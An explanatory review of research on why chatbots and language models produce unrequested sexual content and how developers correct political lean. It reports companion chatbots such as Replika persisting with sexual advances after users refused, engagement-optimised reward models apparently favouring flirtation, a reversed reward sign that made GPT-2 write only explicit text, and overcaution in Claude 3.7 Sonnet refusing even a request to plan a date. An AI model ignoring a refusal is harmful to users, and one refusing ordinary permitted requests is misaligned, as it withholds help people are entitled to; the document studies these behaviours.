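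Some of the behaviour came from Luka's product decisions. Users reported that the chatbot sent a blurred, apparently sexual picture, followed by an offer of a paid subscription. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Luka let the chatbot's avatars send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after the company restricted erotic roleplay. Luka set the prices and added the picture feature, so these complaints are poor evidence of a model's default. The cases where the chatbot ignored users' refusals are more relevant, although a company that wanted to sell romance had little reason to train its chatbot to drop the subject.

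Other studies contain similar accounts. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, 665 posts, or 20.2%, described risky or unwanted behaviour by chatbots. Many of these described unsolicited advances or a sudden jump to explicit content, but the 20.2% also includes other kinds of behaviour. One person interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that an AI companion turned every topic into something sexual. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account of a chatbot that, when asked to stop, said it would continue. All these people chose to talk about their experiences, so their accounts do not show how common such behaviour is.

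Simulated users avoid that problem. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten models played companion characters while another model played the user and tried to draw out one of 13 kinds of harm. One kind was sexual misconduct, which includes unwanted advances and persistence after a refusal. The companions showed the targeted harm in 9.8% of one-exchange conversations and 28.1% of seven-exchange conversations. The first reply was already harmful in only 16% of the seven-exchange conversations that showed harm.

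These failure rates combine all 13 kinds of harm, including disinformation and infidelity, and the simulated user had instructions to apply pressure, so they are not rates of sexual forwardness. They do suggest that single-message tests miss much of what goes wrong in companion conversations. Averaged over all conversation lengths, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna failed 3.8% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B failed 43.2% of the time, although both played the same characters. How a model behaves as a companion evidently depends in part on how its developer trained it.

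### Roleplay platforms

Users of a roleplay platform write characters for a language model to play, and they share those characters with other users. The model therefore receives instructions from a character's creator as well as from the person chatting with it.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, examined 376 chatbots tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", a common warning for sexual or violent material) on one such site, FlowGPT. The researchers asked the 279 that played characters for examples of what they and the user could do together. The question is neutral, so a sexual answer counts as the chatbot introducing sexual content.

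Of the 279 characters with an adult label, 69 (24.7%) started by proposing something openly sexual and 92 (33.0%) by flirting. The largest group, 107 characters (38.4%), suggested ordinary activities such as watching films or playing video games, and the other 11 were cold or hostile.

The researchers also analysed 307 conversations that users had made public. They ran two automatic detectors, one based on ChatGPT and one from Google, on the user's text and the chatbot's text separately. The ChatGPT detector flagged the chatbot's text as sexual but not the user's in 70 conversations (22.8%), and Google's detector did so in 51 (16.6%).

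Those percentages include conversations in which the user wrote sexual messages, where it was hard to tell whether the chatbot had introduced the sexual content. In conversations where the user wrote nothing sexual, the chatbot produced sexual text in 70 of 162 (43%) according to the ChatGPT detector and 51 of 186 (27%) according to Google's.

It is less clear whether the users had asked for the sexual content. They had opened a chatbot with an adult tag, often with a suggestive name or picture. The researchers set the ChatGPT detector to flag only explicit language, so a hint or a request to continue could go unflagged. The detector's agreement with human readers on users' messages was only moderate. The researchers also merged each side's messages, which removed their order. Most importantly, they could not see the chatbot creators' instructions. The study shows that people can easily build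 a sexually forward chatbot, but not that the underlying models are forward without such instructions.

Character.AI is a much larger platform, with more than 20 million active users, and it filters sexual content. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit communities for its users. A small group of users complained that characters steered conversations into romance or sex too often and too easily, including in family stories where it was out of place. Complaints about too little sexual content were "far more common". These users objected that the filter blocked even cuddling and kissing, and that characters had become passive and dull.

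This imbalance is some evidence against the idea that such chatbots constantly force sex on unwilling users. But complaints about filters blocking explicit scenes concern compliance with users' requests rather than forwardness, so a platform could give users good reason to complain about both filters and unwanted advances. The study also gives no counts of the two complaints, and people who disliked the advances enough to leave Character.AI would be less likely to post in communities of its users.

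The filter sometimes cut off a reply partway through because the underlying model had begun to write something unacceptable under the filter's rules. Frustration with the filter is therefore not evidence that the model itself was restrained.

Many of the characters also had romantic instructions from the start. Kieserman and colleagues read the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and found that 63% set up or hinted at an intimate relationship with the user, while only 5% set up a clearly non-intimate one. A character described as charming and secretly in love with the user will probably flirt no matter which model plays it.

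### General assistants

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually have no romantic character to play, and their developers train them to limit sexual content. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) tested four of them in April and May 2025 with 20 requests, most of which asked the assistant to play the user's girlfriend. There were five requests at each of four levels of explicitness, from watching a sunset together to graphic description. Lai scored the replies from 0, for a complete refusal to play the part, to 4, for direct or strongly implied sexual activity.

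Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, even one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o engaged with romantic requests but politely redirected anything more explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote freely at the two mildest levels, gave mixed results at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3 was unpredictable, and sometimes wrote that it would keep things respectful and then described intimate touching in the same reply.

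Most of this evidence is about compliance, since the user asked for the content. The exception is the sixth request, which was only mildly suggestive. Claude scored 0 on it and GPT-4o scored 1, but Gemini and DeepSeek scored the maximum of 4. By Lai's levels, these two replies went beyond the request, so they are examples of escalation by widely used, safety-trained assistants.

One request out of 20 cannot establish a rate, and Lai cautions that the set was small. The scoring also seems inconsistent in at least one case. The paper quotes DeepSeek's reply to the eleventh request as an example of explicit engagement but scores it 1, meaning a polite refusal. The user had cast the assistant as a girlfriend, so the test does not show what these models do in conversations about other things.

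Hu and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring that. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 messages, some harmless and the rest covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at every level of severity. The researchers sent each message to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with no system prompt and with the content filters off, so the results reflect the models' training. People then rated the messages and the replies separately.

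| The user's message | Messages | Replies with sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Had no sexual content | 1,061 | 11 (1.0%) |
| Had sexual content | 189 | 47 (24.9%) |

When these two models produced sexual content, they were usually responding to a user who had brought it up. They were about 24 times as likely to give a sexual reply after a sexual message as after any other. Of the 58 sexual replies, only 19% followed a message without sexual content, the lowest such share of the four kinds of harm, compared with 42% for violence.

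Even the 1% may overstate how often the models made anything like an advance, because the annotators could rate a purely factual reply above "safe". For example, after a user mentioned that the thumbscrew was an instrument of torture, one model explained how it worked, and the annotators rated the explanation as moderately violent. Some of the 11 sexual replies may also have been purely factual.

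However, each conversation had only one message and one reply, so it could not include slow escalation or persistence after a refusal. The annotators wrote the messages to test for harm, so the messages do not represent ordinary use. Both models came from OpenAI. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with 600 public prompts and six models from several companies, but did not report how often prompts without sexual content got sexual replies.

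Among work from 2025 and 2026, their main study comes closest to measuring unrequested sexual content in safety-trained assistants. No study from those years appears to have measured how often such assistants introduce it over long, ordinary conversations.

### Models given almost no prompt

If models had a strong tendency to write sexual content, it might show when they could write about anything. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks a text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss when the template was included, but carried on writing when it was left out. The researchers collected 256,000 texts this way.

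The subjects varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models tended to write about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models wrote about religion more often than the others did, in 4.6% of their texts. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

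None of the subjects that the paper reports is sexual. Romance appears only as a subdivision of literature, and the GPT-OSS models wrote little or none of it. These models therefore did not mostly produce sexual text when left to choose, but they may have produced some. The researchers had a GPT-OSS model label each text by discipline, so an explicit short story would probably have counted as literature. They also excluded the 3.8% of texts that the labelling model marked as unknown or failed to label, which would include any explicit material it refused to label.

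Kwon and Zou have published the texts, so anyone could search them for a direct answer. They filtered out some sensitive words before release, though, so a simple keyword search could give too low a count. All 16 models had also been through post-training, which may have suppressed a tendency that the base models had. Removing the chat template makes a model behave less like an assistant, but it does not turn it back into a base model.

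### Where the claim holds

Some companion chatbots and roleplay characters are sexually forward. Replika made advances to people who had refused them, and many FlowGPT characters answered a neutral question with flirtation or a sexual proposal. Each product was built around intimacy or carried an adult label. Nobody has established what share of users received sexual content they did not want.

Safety-trained general assistants, as a group, do not produce unrequested sexual content by default. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 rarely produced sexual content unless the user's message already contained some, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even innocent romance. The clearest exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, escalated after a user asked them to play a girlfriend.

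Many people who make the claim have in mind models without safety training. For those models the question remains open, because none of these studies compared a base model with the assistant built from it. Researchers have made that comparison for political lean.

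## Why models produce sexual content that nobody asked for

Language models can write sexual content largely because their training text contains some. But this is true of nearly all large models, and general assistants still seldom raise the subject with a user who hasn't, so something else must make such content likely at a given moment. The cause can be the story under way, or a product that learns from whatever keeps its users talking. In one training run at OpenAI, it was a programming error.

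### Sexual pages on the web

Much of language models' training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined about 5.8 million pages from the late 2020 edition. They took a list of words and phrases from adult websites and counted how many appeared on each page. They also ranked the pages by how well a model trained on high-quality text, such as Wikipedia, could predict them. Developers often use this kind of score to discard poor pages.

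| Sexual words or phrases on the page | All pages | Best-scoring third | Worst-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

A single match with the word list is weak evidence, since a page of medical advice could contain one. Pages with ten or more matches are probably adult sites, and at the rate the researchers found, an archive of 2.6 billion pages would hold about 19 million of them. These pages were 25 times as common in the third of pages least like Wikipedia as in the third most like it, so a developer who keeps only Wikipedia-like pages removes most of them, even unintentionally. The count is incomplete because a word list misses erotic writing that relies on euphemism, and the researchers had no other method to check it against.

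A later audit, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), suggests a similar scale. The researchers had a language model label three million pages from Common Crawl and two collections derived from it. Harmful pages made up between 2.1% and 4.1% of the text. The share of sexual content must be smaller, because that figure also includes hate, misinformation, crime and self-harm. The researchers counted sex education and similar material separately.

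The share of pornographic content can be much higher in languages with less text online. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an audit of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages in 119 languages. The audit found that pornography made up over 10% of the content for 11 languages, and 24% for one language pair.

Companies seldom publish their training text, but a model's vocabulary gives some evidence of what was in it. Developers build the vocabulary from strings of characters that occur often in a large body of text. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), experts labelled 3,920 Chinese entries from the vocabularies of OpenAI's GPT models. They classed 277 (7%) as adult content and 522 (13%) as online gambling. These figures probably overstate the share of such text, because spam pages repeat the same phrases and so push them into the vocabulary.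 The presence of a subject in the training text is also not enough to make a model bring it up. There were almost twice as many gambling entries as adult ones, yet users don't complain that ChatGPT brings up gambling unprompted.

### Novels and fan fiction

Fiction in the training data matters more than its volume suggests, because a model predicts the next words from the words before them. Whether a model adds a sex scene to a love story depends mainly on how often similar stories in the training data contained one, not on the share of explicit text in the data as a whole. Suppose that the training data has 10,000 documents, of which 200 are love stories, and that 60 of those love stories contain a sex scene while no other documents are explicit. Only 0.6% of the documents are explicit, but a model that has learned the pattern well will write a sex scene in about 30% of its love stories.

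A model could learn to produce unrequested sexual content from BookCorpus, a collection of free self-published novels that Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used for early GPT models. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained the original files and found that 26.1% of the books were romances, compared with 16.0% of the titles listed on Smashwords, the site they came from. Another 5.4% were in the vampire category. One novel carried a warning that it was for adults only and might contain explicit sex, and its Smashwords tags included "alpha male" and "submissive female".

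About 1.3% of the sentences in BookCorpus contained a word from a standard list of obscenities. Many were harmless, such as "oh, shit", which appeared 250 times, but a random sample also included some pornographic dialogue, though Bandy and Vincent did not measure how much. They warned that a model trained on many books like the adults-only novel could easily write similar scenes in very different contexts.

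Smashwords hides erotica from its public listings unless a visitor changes a setting. Bandy and Vincent think this is probably why they could list only about 412,000 of the site's 565,000 books. The makers of BookCorpus do not mention changing the setting. If they left it unchanged, the explicit scenes in their collection came mostly from books filed under ordinary genres such as romance. A model trained on those books would learn that sex scenes appear in stories not labelled as erotic, which is close to what users complain about when they get sexual content they didn't request.

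Dataset builders have sometimes left out sexual fiction. The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, does not include stories from Literotica, a site for short erotic fiction. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they downloaded and processed the stories but then dropped them. One reason was that the stories contained a lot of stereotyping, including racial fetishes. Another was that the site needed more investigation than they had given their other sources.

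Their remaining reason for excluding Literotica was that it would have been the collection's only source of short fiction, which they expected to bias the model. They had already decided against fan fiction, of which there are hundreds of gigabytes online, because other text was easier to obtain. A model trained on short stories only from an erotica site might well respond to "write me a short story" with erotica.

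Gao and colleagues kept a newer version of BookCorpus with 17,868 books. Bandy and Vincent counted 18% of these as romances. Pythia therefore learned from plenty of romance even without Literotica. The builders generally preferred documenting troubling material to removing it, because they meant the collection for models with many uses.

Fan fiction may have reached other models through Common Crawl. Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site with more than 15 million works, did not block Common Crawl's software until December 2022, according to *FicSim* (2025). Common Crawl's earlier copies of the web could include the site's stories. Many of those stories are not explicit, and no audit has established how much explicit fiction current commercial models were trained on.

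### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is an example of an open-ended story game built on models with little or no safety training. The Utah company Latitude launched it in December 2019. A player typed an action, such as opening a door, and the model wrote what happened next. The game first ran on GPT-2 and, from July 2020, on the much stronger GPT-3, both OpenAI text predictors that Latitude had fine-tuned for adventure stories. OpenAI required most customers to filter out sexual content but exempted Latitude.

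The game gained 100,000 players in its first month. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some of them valued how well it wrote about sex, while others complained that it raised the subject "unbidden". Some players had only tried to mount a dragon to travel. The model had presumably been trained on both senses of "mount" and continued with the sexual one. Within days of the launch, Latitude's cofounder Nick Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. Players also noticed early on that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

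In the spring of 2021, OpenAI discovered through a new monitoring system that some players were prompting the game to write such scenes. Around the same time, a player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. The player downloaded several hundred thousand adventures created over four days in April and analysed 188,000 of them. Of these, 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit.

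Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, later described the episode in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He wrote that the stories quickly turned into sexual fantasies, "sometimes initiated by users, sometimes by the AI itself". He also mentioned an analysis that found more than 30% of conversations to be explicitly lewd. This is probably the player's analysis, so it should not count as a second measurement. His statement about who began the scenes is more useful, because he had access to OpenAI's evidence and the player's figure does not show this, but he did not say how often the AI began them.

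The 31% isn't the rate at which the model introduced sexual content unprompted, because players could also write erotic adventures on purpose, which Wired describes as a popular use of the game. Adventures were also long, and one explicit word could be enough for the analysis to flag the whole story. If a model had a 0.4% chance of using such a word in each reply, about a third of adventures with 100 replies would contain one. Once an explicit word is in the story, the passages most like it in the training text are sex scenes, so the next reply is more likely to be explicit too. A single explicit reply can therefore turn the rest of an adventure sexual unless the player deletes it, which AI Dungeon allowed.

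Latitude has since admitted that the training text was partly at fault. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, players discovered "unsafe data" in Latitude's fine-tuning material. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI had also trained its base model on unsafe material, so the game still produced unsafe content. Latitude had meanwhile been banning players automatically when its filters detected forbidden content, and it concedes that it banned some for text they had not written.

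The company's admission is stronger evidence than the complaints alone, because it had an interest in blaming its players but accepted that its own data was partly responsible. However, it also put part of the blame on OpenAI, with which it had fallen out by then, and it did not publish the data or say how much of it was unsafe.

AI Dungeon comes closest of the recorded cases to supporting the popular claim about models without safety training, because its models introduced sexual content that some players did not want. But those models had been fine-tuned on material that Latitude had not screened properly, and they were writing fantasy adventures for an audience that included people who enjoyed erotica. The same base models might have behaved differently if people had used them to draft business letters.

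### Learning from what keeps users talking

A company can also make a chatbot more intimate without adding any text about sex, by training it on signs of user interest, if users who enjoy intimacy produce more of those signs than others do. Two experiments published in 2023 show how strongly training on such signs can change a chatbot. Neither measured sexual content, so applying their results to it is an inference.

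Chai is an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of GPT-J (an open model with six billion parameters) fine-tuned on novels. They had found that training on ordinary conversations made a chatbot bland.

They then trained a reward model on records of what users had done, without asking anyone to compare answers. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a certain number of messages after it. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, four in the early tests, and the app showed the user only the one that the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N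 selection, leaves the chatbot unchanged.

In live tests, adding the reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer. In groups of at least 10,000 new users, it also raised the share who kept coming back by more than 30%. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, studied what else changes when a chatbot is selected in this way. They used 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to the public, along with users' replies. They trained several reward models, each to predict a different sign of interest, and used each one to choose among 20 candidate replies. GPT-3.5 then checked the chosen replies for unwanted qualities.

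| How the researchers chose the reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual reply | 17% | 9% |
| Most likely to get any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get an answer of 20 words or more | 17% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of 5 words or more | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing the replies most likely to get an answer raised BlenderBot's share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provoked users write back. Human judges did not like these replies any better than the usual ones. Choosing for joy instead halved the usual share to 8.5%, and judges preferred the results. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 replies. If that was the sample size, the rise was only 15 messages and could be partly chance, though the fall is less likely to be due to chance.

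Suppose a companion chatbot flirts once with each of ten users. Eight leave without answering. The other two enjoy it, and each receives 100 flirtatious replies in total, answering all but the last. The company's records contain 208 flirtatious replies, of which users answered 198, or 95%. A reward model trained only on whether users answered would score flirtation very highly even though most users left because of it, since each of them contributed only one record and each user who enjoyed it contributed 100.

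A better reward model would avoid part of this mistake. Chai's took the recent conversation as input, so it could learn that flirting works with users who flirt back and fails with users who are discussing their homework. In the example, only two of the ten opening flirtations got an answer. This kind of feedback therefore probably encourages chatbots to escalate conversations that are already romantic more than to introduce romance unprompted.

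Selecting among candidate replies can still make an uncommon kind of reply common. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's candidates are flirtatious and the reward model always scores those highest. The user then sees a flirtatious reply whenever at least one candidate is flirtatious, which happens 19% of the time with four candidates and 64% of the time with 20, the number used in the BlenderBot experiment. A chatbot fine-tuned on novels might well start with a higher share of flirtatious candidates than one trained on customer service.

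Iconiq, which makes the chatbot Kuki, said that a quarter of the more than one billion messages Kuki had received were sexual or romantic (Tong, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Reuters, March 2023). Iconiq says it designed Kuki to deflect such advances. A company that trained a chatbot on its longest conversations without checking their content could end up with a lot of romantic material in its training data.

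Training models to elicit joy from users instead of replies might not prevent this. It made BlenderBot less controversial, but a compliment can delight a user without being controversial, and this training would reward it. Chai Research has released its conversations and models, so other researchers could check whether its reward models score flirtatious replies above friendly ones.

### How Replika became romantic

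The companion chatbot Replika is the best-known case in which users complained of unwanted advances, and people who ran it disagree about how it became romantic. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, says users steered it toward romance. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, says the company emphasized sexual content because it sold subscriptions.

Kuyda gave her account in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, shortly after Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023. The later part of the transcript swaps the speakers' names, so her answers there appear under the name of the host, Nathan Labenz. She said she had built Replika as a friend for lonely people. When it launched in 2017, about 90% of its replies were scripted or stored, and a generative model wrote the rest. Users then discovered that an unfiltered model could produce all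 sorts of content, and a minority took their conversations beyond flirting.

The company first reacted, around 2018, by forbidding this. Kuyda said it changed its mind after hearing from users who had disabilities, had lost a partner or could not have a relationship for some other reason. She said this all happened long before the company began charging. By 2023 the proportions had reversed, and generative models wrote about 90% of the replies. Kuyda estimated that around 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, which she had not foreseen.

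Her account is plausible because the chatbot moved from scripted to generated replies. A scripted chatbot can flirt only if someone writes the line, but a generative model can draw on the romances in its training text. Kuyda also said the company had never built features around sexual content and could have made tens of millions of dollars a month as an adult product.

Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years, told Reuters that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. He said Replika put more emphasis on such content once it realised that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex. She acknowledged that it had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures to accompany a short experiment in which the chatbot sent users "hot selfies", but she did not consider the pictures sexual because the characters were not fully naked.

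Kuyda and Rodichev both have something to gain from their accounts. Kuyda was defending her company after Italy's data protection agency banned its app over sexual content, and Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company. But much of what they say is compatible, because Kuyda mostly describes how the romance began, while Rodichev mostly describes what the company did once it noticed the demand. Users may have started the romance before the company had subscriptions to sell.

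The product gives some support to Rodichev. Users who paid $69.99 a year could make the chatbot their romantic partner, so the company earned money from romance, whatever it thought of explicit sex. Kuyda's description of the selfies and advertisements also fits poorly with her statement that the company built nothing around sexual content. In the reviews collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, complaints of harassment rose when the company introduced the selfies.

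Neither account establishes whether Replika learned to make advances from its users' behaviour. In the first part of the interview, Kuyda said that the company measured how people felt after conversations and that she hoped to train models to make people happier. Labenz later asked whether data from users who wanted erotic roleplay was changing the chatbot's behaviour for everyone else. Kuyda did not answer the question, and said instead that people with such different wishes should not have to share one app. If the company did train on those conversations, Replika would be a real example of the feedback that the Chai and BlenderBot experiments only suggest.

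### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, OpenAI researchers tried to train a GPT-2 model to write cheerful text, but it learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the experiment, an early use of RLHF. The model had 774 million parameters, and the researchers had first fine-tuned it on BookCorpus. It read a short extract from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Raters saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Their instructions told them to treat anything sexually explicit or otherwise offensive as "strongly negative" and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then trained GPT-2 to maximise

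r − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, and the second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the model's text close to what it wrote before this training. In a related test without the penalty, GPT-2 produced continuations such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier that supplied the reward gave them a 99.97% probability of being positive.

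A bug introduced when the code was reorganised reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, according to both the paper and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent.

That explanation most likely means that the bug reversed the whole expression, including the penalty, and then reversed the penalty again. The second reversal cancelled the first for the penalty, which worked as intended, but the score stayed reversed. A single reversal should have turned the penalty into a bonus for strange text. Neither account includes the faulty formula, but this is the only possible combination that fits the result.

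| | Expression to maximise | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | r − β × log(new ÷ old) | Fluent text that raters like |
| Whole expression reversed | −r + β × log(new ÷ old) | Text that raters dislike, and that the old model would almost never write |
| The faulty run | −r − β × log(new ÷ old) | Fluent text that raters dislike |

In the exact solution for RLHF, with the sign of r reversed, the new probability of each continuation is proportional to its old probability times exp(−r / β). Suppose that 1% of GPT-2's continuations were initially explicit, that they scored 3 points below the rest, and that β was 0.25. Training then changes the odds of explicit text by a factor of exp(3 / 0.25) = exp(12), or about 163,000. With the intended signs, it divides the odds by this factor, leaving about six explicit continuations in every hundred million. The faulty signs cause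 it to multiply the odds instead, and 99.9% of continuations become explicit.

The reversed reward for cheerfulness produced explicit text rather than misery, probably because of the instructions to raters. Raters could choose a gloomy continuation if the other three were worse, but they were forbidden to choose an explicit one. The reward model therefore probably learned to give explicit text its lowest scores, which the reversal turned into the highest. The instructions applied equally to other offensive content, such as slurs, and the researchers do not explain why the model produced sexual content instead. BookCorpus may be the reason. After training on its thousands of romances, the model would have rated a sex scene as a likely way to continue a novel, and the KL penalty favours text that was already likely before the reward was applied.

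The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting raters halt a run, just as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

The case shows that GPT-2 could write explicit text and that the reward model had learned to recognise it from a few thousand human choices. If the sign of the reward is reversed, training pushes a model towards whatever raters were clearly told to reject. If the instructions had told raters never to choose a recipe, the same bug might have produced a model that wrote only recipes, provided it had been trained on enough of them.

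The faulty run rewarded GPT-2 for sexual content at every step, so the case does not show that models drift towards such content when left alone. With the correct signs, the same raters, instructions and training would have made explicit text rarer than in the starting model.

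## How developers correct the political lean

A developer who wants to remove a political lean first has to choose what to replace it with. "Neutral" can mean several things, which lead to different answers to a question such as whether voters should have to show photo identification.

| Target | How the model would answer |
|---|---|
| Centrist views | Yes, as long as the state gives a free card to anyone who needs one |
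| No views | It has no opinions on political questions |
| Mirroring the user | Yes to a user who has complained about fraud, no to one who has complained about voter suppression |
| Even-handedness | The best case for each side, with equal depth and care |
| Accuracy | People very rarely impersonate other voters, and large studies find that ID laws reduce turnout little or not at all |

The accurate answer is awkward for both American parties, since Republicans often defend these laws as a protection against fraud and Democrats often say they keep people from voting. It also doesn't settle whether to support the laws. Someone may support them because they make people trust elections, or oppose them because the state should not add unnecessary obstacles to voting. Developers can therefore use accuracy as the target for the factual part of the question, but they need another target for the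 rest.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) argues against training a model to adopt each user's views, hold centrist ones or claim to have none. Adopting each user's views would be "pandering and insincere". Centrist views are still a single political outlook, even if few people would call it extreme. Models pick up leanings in training whether or not anyone intends it, so a model that learns to deny having any will seem more objective than it is. Anthropic proposed to train Claude to be honest about whatever views it ended up with and open-minded about other people's.

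Anthropic's later *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a more reticent model. It makes even-handedness the target, alongside factual accuracy, and lists some of the traits the company has trained into its models since early 2024. These include avoiding offering opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control, and answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A model can keep an opinion private and still be honest about having one, but a model that leans left and hides it well would give users the false impression that Anthropic warned about in 2024.

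*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. Moderate views are also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Because a model's output is partly random, even a model that is balanced on average can give a slanted answer. Some models can still be much more neutral than others, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to get closer to neutrality.

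They describe eight ways to do so, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe and clear but unhelpful, and it creates a new bias if the model refuses one side more often. Presenting every reasonable view is fair but makes answers long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling an answer as slanted doesn't remove the slant, and biased models can influence even people who know about the bias. Mirroring the user's views respects their choice but may reinforce what they already believe. Society could also accept that every model leans and rely on competition between models with different leanings, but most current models lean the same way.

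### A small set of chosen answers

The most direct correction is to write the answers one wants and train the model on them. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, showed how little text this can take. They worked at OpenAI with versions of GPT-3 that had between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, and followed seven steps:

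1. Choose the topics, in this case eight sensitive ones.
2. Describe how the model should treat each topic.
3. Write questions. They wrote 80, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted the model's weak points.
4. Write the answers. A professional writer produced them, at 40 to 340 words each.
5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers.
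6. Test it on new questions.
7. Add examples where the results are weak, and repeat.

The 80 training answers total at most about 27,000 words, which is shorter than most novels. Human raters who did not know which model wrote each answer found that the fine-tuned models' answers matched the intended positions significantly better, and the largest models improved most. Copies fine-tuned instead on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia produced less toxic text than the original models but more than the copies trained on the chosen answers, so good writing alone does not explain the result. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within 1% of the original.

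As a side effect, the fine-tuning created new associations. When the researchers had the models describe groups of people, the fine-tuned models used fewer slurs and stereotypes, but their most common words now included "tomboy" for women, "heterosexual" for Muslims and "intelligence" for Jews. Eighty answers cannot cover everything a model should associate with a group, and training on them also changes associations that nobody considered.

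Solaiman and Dennison did not measure a left–right lean. Their method works for any set of positions, so it replaces the model's leanings with those of whoever writes the answers. They acknowledged that their choices reflected an American point of view.

### Training a character

Character training gives the model general traits to follow instead of answers to copy. Anthropic first used it on Claude 3. Its researchers write a list of traits in the first person, and Claude generates messages a user might send that relate to each trait. Claude then writes several answers to each message, guided by the traits, and ranks them by how well they fit. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings. No person rates the answers, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

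One political trait is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Because Claude ranks the answers, its own sense of balance determines which ones count as respectful. If it places the political centre too far left, the training could preserve that mistake. Anthropic's two accounts give no before-and-after figures for the political traits.

An open version of the method does have figures, though for other traits. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 characters, such as loving, sarcastic or poetic. They had a larger model write answers in character, and trained each small model to produce answers like these rather than its ordinary ones. Each small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

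The researchers tested whether the trained model would stay in character by having the original model answer a question in its usual voice, then asking the trained model to "tell me more". They then used a classifier to identify the character from the second reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both. Training on the reflections and conversations therefore helped the model stay in character when the conversation had started out of character.

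The training also weakened opposing traits that the written descriptions did not mention. This could help or hinder a political correction. A model trained to be fair might become fairer on subjects nobody listed. On the persona account, though, training a trait such as thoughtfulness could also give the model the politics of people who write thoughtfully.

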